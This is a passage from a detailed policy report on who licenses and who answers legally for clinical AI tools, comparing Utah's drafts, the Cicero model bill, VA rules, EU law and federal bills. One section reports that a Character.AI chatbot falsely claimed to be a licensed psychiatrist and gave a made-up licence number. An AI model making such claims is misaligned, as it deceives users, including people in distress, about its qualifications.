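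Under this definition, only the first phase of Doctronic's pilot has meaningful review, because physicians check afterwards in the second phase and check only a sample in the third. The last exclusion also applies to ordinary advisory tools. If a hospital gives a radiologist 40 seconds for each scan, its "assistive" tool could legally belong in another class.

Hospitals would have to record, for every AI tool, which version they are running, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output, whom they notify when it fails, and who answers legal claims. They could not make using a tool a condition of employment. This would help radiologists who must now either use a product and accept its risks or find another job.

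The draft's presumption for clinicians applies when an AI output is wrong and nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can rebut it by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption should help a physician who receives only a risk score more than a radiologist, because the radiologist also has the scan, and the patient's expert can point to a tumour on it. Hospitals and developers don't get the presumption, and they remain responsible for how they select, configure and monitor the system.

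The rules on autonomous systems are more radical. Anyone who controls such a system would count as a healthcare provider. A patient could sue these providers for malpractice and recover the full damages from any one of them. Suppose an AI app misses a patient's melanoma and a jury awards $2 million. If the developer has only $500,000, the patient could collect the other $1.5 million from the telehealth company that offered the app, even if the developer was mostly at fault. The patient wouldn't first have to prove which company made which mistake.

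The weakness is the definition of control, which includes the "practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable a system. Nonalgorithmic asks whether a hospital that configures a system would qualify. The ability to disable a system would cover even more hospitals, because almost any hospital can switch off a tool it has installed. A model supplier that can cut off a developer's access might also count. Large companies with only a small part in the decision could then become the main targets, and some would probably refuse to supply autonomous tools in Utah or demand indemnities from the other parties.

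Treating developers as providers could also benefit them. Utah limits non-economic damages in most malpractice cases to $450,000, and a developer that owes the duties of a provider could reasonably argue that the limit should apply to it too. A developer in Indiana would struggle to make that argument because it falls outside the state's malpractice scheme.

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Under the present rules, the office can grant two 12-month extensions, so an agreement could last three years at most. Under the draft, companies would therefore know what they would owe an injured patient, but a successful product would not receive anything like a permanent licence.

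### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the August version of its model bill, would create a new kind of healthcare provider, the company that runs the AI. All fully autonomous services would need a licence, as would most AI that acts under a clinician's supervision.

A company would usually start with a provisional license for at least two years. The regulator could limit the license to certain places, conditions or numbers of patients, and could require physicians to review the AI's first cases. To get a full license, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. This resembles a physician's residency, in which supervised work is followed by more independence.

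| | Physician's licence | Utah agreement | Cicero licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | An individual | A company, for one described product | A company |
| Evidence of competence | Degree, examinations and residency | Expert review, then agreement with physicians during the pilot | A trial period measured against human performance |
| How long it lasts | Renewable throughout a career | 12 months, with up to two extensions | Renewable after the trial |
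| Insurance | Not compulsory in many states | Malpractice insurance or self-insurance | Compulsory, with tail cover and a bond |
| Use in another state | Needs that state's permission, which the Compact can speed up | None | Another state with the same law must usually grant a licence |

Other parts of the bill have no equivalent in physician licensing. If the regulator missed its deadline, normally 90 days after the application is complete, the company would automatically get a temporary licence once an official swore that it met the minimum requirements. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board, on which healthcare professionals would hold four of the nine seats. Other licensing boards, including the medical board, could not discipline the company or restrict the use of its services.

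The institute justifies this by warning that established professions may use regulation to protect their incomes. The concern is fair, and critics have long made the same complaint about physicians' control of medical boards. But a two-thirds rule lets four members block a restriction that the other five consider necessary for safety.

The bill's insurance terms are more convincing. Coverage must match that of human specialists while "taking into account the scale of patient encounters", which matters because a faulty update can injure hundreds of patients. A regulator that applied the bill's example limits of $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total to a national service would ignore its scale.

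During the trial period, the bill would cap the non-economic damages a patient can recover at an amount each state chooses. The cap protects companies that substantially comply with the law, except in cases such as gross negligence. Patients of a fully autonomous service must be told about it in advance. The cap is meant to attract companies to the market. But it also makes patients bear more of the cost of mistakes when the AI is least proven, whereas malpractice law doesn't normally reduce damages because a physician is new.

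The bill makes companies keep each version of their software for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. However, it exempts components the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. In many products, such a model makes the diagnosis. An investigator could recover the developer's instructions to the model but could not find out how the model would have answered.

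The bill also appears as a draft titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of mostly conservative state legislators, posted the draft for its members to debate, which does not make it ALEC policy.

### Recognising another state's decision

A state that adopted the Cicero bill would have to license a company that already holds a current, unrestricted authorisation for a substantially similar service in another state. It could refuse if the first state's rules protect patients materially less, if the company is in trouble with a regulator, or if the company wants to do more than the first state allows. The new state would normally waive the two-year trial. A separate provision covers companies still in another state's trial programme, so companies in Utah's pilots might find it easier to enter a similar programme elsewhere.

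The Compact also speeds up licensing in additional states, but its members agree beforehand on who is eligible. A physician must start in a state where they live, work or have another real connection. Under the Cicero bill, a company could start wherever approval is easiest. A stricter state could refuse to recognise that approval, but it would first have to study the other state's system and support its refusal with evidence.

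The Compact and the Cicero bill also differ on discipline. If a physician's principal state revokes their licence, the Compact automatically applies the same status to the licences they obtained through it in other states. The Cicero bill has no such mechanism, so each state would have to act against the company separately. Any recognition scheme for AI needs shared suspensions at least as much as the Compact does, because a faulty version of an AI is the same in every state, whereas a physician who is dangerous in Utah might conceivably practise safely in a different job in Idaho.

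Still, there is a good case for states to give some recognition to one another's trials. If all fifty states ran a two-year trial of the same software, they would mostly repeat one another's work. A new state would learn something only if its patients differed from those in the earlier trials, as they might if developers had tested a skin tool mainly on people with pale skin. That state could ask for evidence on the patients who differed and accept the earlier results for the rest.

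### Pennsylvania's lawsuit

In May 2026, Pennsylvania took action against Character Technologies, the California company behind Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, one of its chatbots falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The law firm calls Pennsylvania's action the first state enforcement action against Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine.

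As in California's prosecution of Hageseth, a state is using an old licensing law against someone who reaches its residents from elsewhere. But Hageseth was a physician who knew he was prescribing, whereas Character Technologies can argue that it provides entertainment. It has long displayed notices that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. The state can reply that a specific licence number makes a false claim more believable, and that a person in distress may not take the claim as fiction.

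The company is also likely to raise a free-speech defence, as it did in *Garcia*, the Florida case about a teenager's suicide. *Chiles* has since strengthened the argument that talk between a therapist and a client is speech. In MacDonald's case, the Third Circuit accepted that medical advice can be speech but still upheld New Jersey's licensing law. Pennsylvania is also in the Third Circuit, so that ruling should help the state.

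The ruling on New Jersey's licensing law may help states less with AI than with physicians, because the judges relied on how little the law burdened physicians, who could get a New Jersey licence in weeks for $700. An AI company cannot get a physician's licence, so the same requirement effectively bans its software, which is harder to justify as a slight burden. A state might therefore find it easier to defend punishing unlicensed AI companies if it created a licence they could realistically obtain.

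Pennsylvania can probably avoid this difficulty if it concentrates on the false credentials. States have long been able to punish people who pretend to be doctors, and the Constitution gives little protection to commercial deception. But winning on that ground would not decide whether an AI that identifies itself as software practises medicine when it diagnoses someone. If the court reached that question and ruled for the state, the ruling would create a problem for many general-purpose chatbots, since people ask them about their symptoms every day.

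A 2026 Maine law bars licensed mental health professionals from using AI that interacts independently with patients, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The rule is clear and easy to enforce against a therapist. As described, however, it regulates the professionals, so it may not cover an app that operates without a therapist.

### Should software have a licence at all?

Eric Bressman and colleagues argue in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for licensing AI. They say device regulation works best when a product has a narrow, fixed purpose, but a modern AI model can take on a wide range of clinical tasks, as a physician can. States already regulate people with broad abilities by requiring evidence of competence and a period of supervised practice, limiting what each profession may do, and keeping the power to discipline.

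Licensing tests could work better for AI than for physicians. A physician's examination covers a small sample of the cases they may later face, while a regulator could test software on 50,000 cases in an afternoon, including many rare diseases. But the software may change the following week. A licence would have to specify which updates a company can make freely and which require new tests, because otherwise the version used on patients would soon differ from the one that passed.

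The Cicero Institute also argues that people will use medical AI whether or not states approve, so it is safer to bring it into a system with insurance and supervision. Its bill does this only partly, because the exemption for advisory AI would still cover many apps that patients use directly, which are the unregulated consumer tools the institute warns about.

Opponents think licensing treats a product as if it were a professional. Public Citizen objects to this in general and to the renewals in particular. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association told the medical board in June that her organisation does not believe AI should replace care, but she was willing to consider gradual use, starting with guidelines on what AI can already do. A licence also tends to suggest that the state vouches for its holder. Utah insists that its pilots are not endorsements, but under the Cicero bill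 a fully autonomous service would introduce itself to patients as an "Autonomous AI Provider" licensed by their state.

The objection to treating software as a professional is stronger against licensing the AI itself as a practitioner than against licensing the company, since states already license organizations such as hospitals and pharmacies. Through a company license, a state can require insurance, records and someone to answer complaints. Because software has no sense of professional duty, the regulator has to check its results more often than it would a physician's.

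State boards do not yet have a common standard for those checks. Slides among the Utah medical board's papers list two gaps, the lack of a framework for an AI's competence, scope or oversight and the lack of a standard way to report near misses. At the June meeting, Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance covers AI that assists a clinician, not AI that works autonomously. His colleague Frank Meyers said the federation hoped its workgroups would produce guidelines to help Utah and other states build their own systems. If those guidelines included a shared test and a way for states to tell one another about suspensions, states could recognise one another's AI licences without having to trust the state that first approved the product.

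## What do federal and European rules offer instead?

Even with a common test for AI tools, each state could still refuse to admit them. Congress has taken that power away from states for clinicians employed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans. The European Union (EU) applies the law of the clinician's country, rather than the patient's, to telemedicine between member countries. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules on clinical AI and on lawsuits over it, and some of these proposals would override state law.

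### One licence for treating veterans

Section 1730C of title 38 of the U.S. Code, *Licensure of health care professionals providing treatment via telemedicine*, lets VA clinicians with a full licence from any one state treat VA patients remotely anywhere in the country, wherever the clinician is. A psychiatrist licensed only in Ohio can therefore live in Colorado and treat a veteran in Maine.

*Health care professionals practicing via telehealth*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that the VA last amended in October 2025, bars states from refusing or revoking a licence because a clinician has practised telehealth under it. The rule also overrides conflicting state laws on matters such as in-person first examinations, signed consent and prescribing controlled drugs, although federal drug law still applies.

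Maine gives up a good deal under this arrangement, because its medical board cannot keep the psychiatrist out and its veterans have to rely on Ohio's licensing and the VA's own quality standards. The loss is easier to accept because a single organisation hires the psychiatrist, keeps the records and answers for mistakes. The rule excludes clinicians who work for the VA under contract, such as a private radiologist who reads a veteran's scan.

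### When the government is the defendant

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. For malpractice by VA employees, this suit replaces any claim against the clinician personally. Veterans can sue in the federal court where they live without having to establish minimum contacts. The Treasury pays any damages, so compensation doesn't depend on the clinician's insurance.

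The Federal Tort Claims Act applies the law of the place where the negligent act occurred, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a VA radiologist in Texas misses a tumour on the scan of a veteran in Washington, the negligence happened in Texas, so a court starts with Texas law even if the veteran has never been there.

A court may not end up applying Texas law, however. In *Richards v. United States* (1962), an airliner crashed in Missouri, allegedly because federal officials had failed to enforce safety rules at a maintenance depot in Oklahoma. The Supreme Court held that the Act requires courts to apply the whole law of the state where the negligence occurred, including its rules for choosing which state's law governs. Oklahoma's rules called for Missouri law, which capped damages for a death at $15,000. The airline had already paid the families that much, so they got nothing from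 the government.

Texas's "most significant relationship" test could likewise send the veteran's case back to Washington law. If the veteran had $1 million in economic losses and $2 million in non-economic losses, he or she would recover $3 million under Washington law but $1.25 million under Texas law, because courts generally let the government use the damages caps that protect private doctors. Damages can therefore depend on which state's law applies, even though the VA has one licensing rule for the whole country.

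Suing the government has other drawbacks. The veteran must first file a claim with the VA, normally within two years, and may have to wait six months before going to court. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. Lawyers may take no more than 25% of a judgment, which leaves more for the veteran but can make it hard to find a lawyer for a small case.

Veterans also have an option that does not depend on state law. Under section 1151 of title 38, the VA pays disability compensation when its care leaves a veteran with an additional disability, if the VA was at fault or the outcome was not reasonably foreseeable. A veteran harmed by an AI error that nobody can explain might find this test easier to meet than an ordinary negligence test. If the veteran also wins damages for the same injury, the VA withholds payments until the amount withheld equals the award.

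The VA's approach suits advisory AI fairly well. If a VA radiologist carelessly accepts a wrong AI output, the government is liable, as it would be for any other misread scan. But a private developer is a contractor, and the Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors' negligence, so the veteran would have to sue the developer under state law.

These federal rules fit autonomous AI poorly because the licensing rule covers individuals and the Tort Claims Act covers the negligence of government employees. If software acted before any employee saw the case, the veteran would have to show that an employee had chosen or monitored it carelessly. The government could reply that choosing the tool was a policy judgement, which the Act protects from lawsuits.

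Congress has already extended the Act's malpractice cover to staff at many federally funded community health centres, who count as federal employees for this purpose but still need state licences. Congress could do the same for a telehealth programme that uses AI, but taxpayers would then pay for the programme's mistakes.

### The Austrian dentist and the German clinic

The EU's highest court first ruled on cross-border telemedicine in a case about invisible braces. Patients booked online with a partner dentist in Austria, who took their history, scanned their jaws and did any preliminary treatment at her own practice. A German company, DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, held the contract with the patient, provided the braces and checked progress through photographs that patients sent by app. The Austrian Dental Chamber asked a court to stop the dentist from taking part, because the German company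 had no Austrian authorisation. A lower court refused, but a higher one largely agreed with the chamber. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU court what EU law required.

On 11 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Asunto C-115/24* (2025), or *UJ v Österreichische Zahnärztekammer*, that providers must supply telemedicine under the law of the country where they are established. The judges relied partly on *Directive 2011/24/EU* (2011), a patients' rights law that treats telemedicine as taking place in the provider's country. The Austrian court had asked whether that rule was only about reimbursing patients, and the EU judges said it applied to everything in the directive, including standards of quality and safety. Austria's limits on who may own a dental practice therefore did not apply to remote care from the German company in the case.

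The ruling covers only care delivered entirely at a distance. UJ's work at her practice remained subject to Austrian law, even though it was part of the same treatment and her patients had no contract with her. The judges classified each service separately, regardless of whether the remote or the in-person part was larger. They said that applying another country's safety, hygiene and liability rules to a physical examination in Austria would leave doctors and patients unsure of the law.

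Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the ruling as meaning that telemedicine companies are only ever subject to the law of their own country. That is right for regulation of the remote care but too broad for other legal matters, including lawsuits. Vienna's medical chamber, the Ärztekammer für Wien, noted in *Grenzüberschreitende Telemedizin* (2025) that the Austrian Supreme Court still had to decide the dispute.

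If American states adopted the European rule, Shannon MacDonald could see her former patient in New Jersey by video on her Massachusetts licence. But New Jersey would lose control over doctors who treat its residents, and a telehealth company could base itself in whichever state supervised it least. The EU limits this risk by setting minimum training requirements for doctors in every member country. American states are arguably better placed to trust one another, because their physicians already take the same national examinations.

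### Who compensates the patient in Europe?

The 2011 directive does not change the EU's separate rules on courts and choice of law. The case about UJ therefore settles who regulates a remote clinician, but not necessarily whose law decides an injured patient's compensation. For most non-contractual injury claims, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. If a German doctor's bad video advice injures a patient in Austria, the patient could therefore have a claim under Austrian law, even though the care had to meet German standards.

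Different rules apply when a patient sues for breach of contract, and the provider may be able to argue that its home country's law governs the claim. The EU judges also relied on a directive about online services, and its home-country rules cover a provider's liability. It is not yet clear how far that helps a telemedicine company in a malpractice case.

The 2011 directive is stricter about liability cover than the many American states that let physicians practise uninsured. It requires the provider's country to have a system of liability insurance or a comparable guarantee, and procedures through which patients can complain and seek a remedy. Providers must tell patients about their cover.

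The 2011 directive's telemedicine rule probably does little for an app that diagnoses patients by itself, because the rule covers healthcare, which the directive defines as services from health professionals. A patient with a claim against the app's developer would mainly rely on product law.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether it runs on a hospital's computers or the developer's servers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A tool released in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update may bring it under the new ones.

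Liability in the EU is strict, and it covers companies that supplied a defective component, which could include the supplier of a general-purpose model, as well as the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. A patient in Vienna injured by a Californian tool should therefore have someone in Europe to sue, whereas an Ohio patient has no such guarantee if Ohio's courts lack jurisdiction over the model supplier.

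The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. Mondaq's *Defective by design* calls the disclosure rule the directive's most significant innovation. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American patients would gain less from this rule because they can already usually demand such documents before trial.

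The directive's presumptions would be more useful to them. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer does not disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

A further presumption applies when, even after disclosure, the patient faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation, for instance because the product is technically complex. The patient then only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

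Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour, and an expert reruns the scan and finds that the developer's previous version flags it while the current one does not. In many American states, the patient would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A European court might accept this result as showing that a defect was likely, and the developer would then have to disprove the defect. However, a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect, because the legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect.

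The old rules let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new directive removes that option, so a producer whose faulty update injured hundreds of people could no longer rely on such a cap. It also allows up to 25 years for claims over injuries that are slow to appear. Each country still decides how much to award for pain and suffering, so compensation varies across countries, and the sums are typically far below what American juries award.

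The directive also leaves negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A patient in Vienna can therefore sue the developer under common EU rules, but can sue the hospital that used the tool badly only under Austrian negligence law. Patients in Indiana face a similar split between two bodies of law.

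### Bills on clinical AI and AI lawsuits

Congress has passed none of the main federal proposals on these subjects. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| PATIENT AI Act (Cassidy) | Discussion draft; comments were due by 1 December | Paying for AI would not by itself decide who is liable |
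| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced in September 2025; not passed | A new federal product liability claim against developers |
| H.R. 238 (Schweikert) | Introduced in January 2025; not passed | None directly; it concerns who may prescribe |
| Right to Override Act (Markey) | Introduced in October 2025; not passed | Little directly; mainly concerns workplace policies and retaliation |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Could block some claims against developers, depending on its wording |

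Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, asked "Who's liable?" at a March 2026 hearing on health data and AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of health data shared with AI tools* (2026). The discussion draft he published on 29 October 2026 addresses clinical AI through payment. Under the draft, Medicare would test paying for autonomous AI, according to Nonalgorithmic.

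Medicare generally relies on state law to determine who may practise medicine, so even if it paid for autonomous AI, the AI would presumably still need something like Utah's agreement unless Congress said otherwise. But Medicare could attach conditions to payment, as it does when hospitals use remote physicians. It could refuse to pay for AI whose developer had no insurance for patients' injuries or kept no record of which version was used. That would give patients some uniform protection without taking power from the states.

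H.R. 238 would also let states block AI prescribing. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), AI could qualify as a prescriber only if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it. The bill would answer one of Gerke's questions about Utah's pilots, whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would protect clinicians who overrule AI. If a hospital punished a radiologist for ignoring an AI flag, the radiologist could use the act against the hospital, but a patient whose tumour the radiologist missed could presumably still sue.

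The AI LEAD Act would help injured patients the most. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of express warranty. This would largely settle whether diagnostic software is a product or just information. As introduced, the bill would also let states keep stronger protections. Patients would still sue their physicians under state malpractice law, with its damage caps and review panels, so their lawyers would have more reason to sue the developer.

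The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before they offer their products there. An injured patient could then start a lawsuit without relying on authorities in another country. Florida requires remote physicians to appoint an agent and also to show that they can pay a claim, which the Act would not require of developers. The federal agent requirement would not apply to a California developer, and an agent's address does not by itself give an Ohio court jurisdiction.

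In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed another way to make it easier to sue AI developers, also only in draft form, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### If Congress overrides state AI laws

Other proposals would limit what states can do. Baker Donelson's *Federal AI Framework and Trump America AI Act* describes two from 2026, neither of which is law: a White House framework that lists federal preemption of state AI laws among its priorities, and a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn.

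In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. Hooper Lundy's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Release Draft "Great American AI Act"* (2026) describes it as an attempt to avoid different rules in each state. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on the development of AI models. The bill would require developers to plan for catastrophic risks and have outside auditors check that they followed their plans.

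Federal device law bars additional state "requirements" without mentioning lawsuits, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict could count as such a requirement. If Congress used similar words in a ban on state "AI laws", a developer could argue that the ban also covers malpractice and product liability law, even though both are much older than AI and apply to everyone.

A patient's claim that a developer trained its model on too few children's scans is the kind most at risk, because it concerns how the developer built the model. A complaint that a hospital used the tool on children despite a warning is about use, not development, and would probably survive. Utah's draft rules on hospital records might survive for the same reason, but its plan to treat developers as healthcare providers would be easier to challenge. Congress could prevent most of this uncertainty by adding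 a sentence that preserves ordinary injury claims.

One national rule would cost developers less than fifty state rules. But the federal duties in the June draft, as Manatt describes them, concern catastrophes, so a developer could meet every one of them and still sell a tool that misses tumours. If the draft also blocked state claims over the model's design, patients whose tumours were missed would lose a remedy and gain no federal protection in its place.

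*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants its proposed liability shield for physicians in both federal and state law. If Congress granted it and also barred claims over how developers build their models, a patient whose tumour was missed might be able to sue only the hospital, and would have to prove that the hospital itself had been careless.
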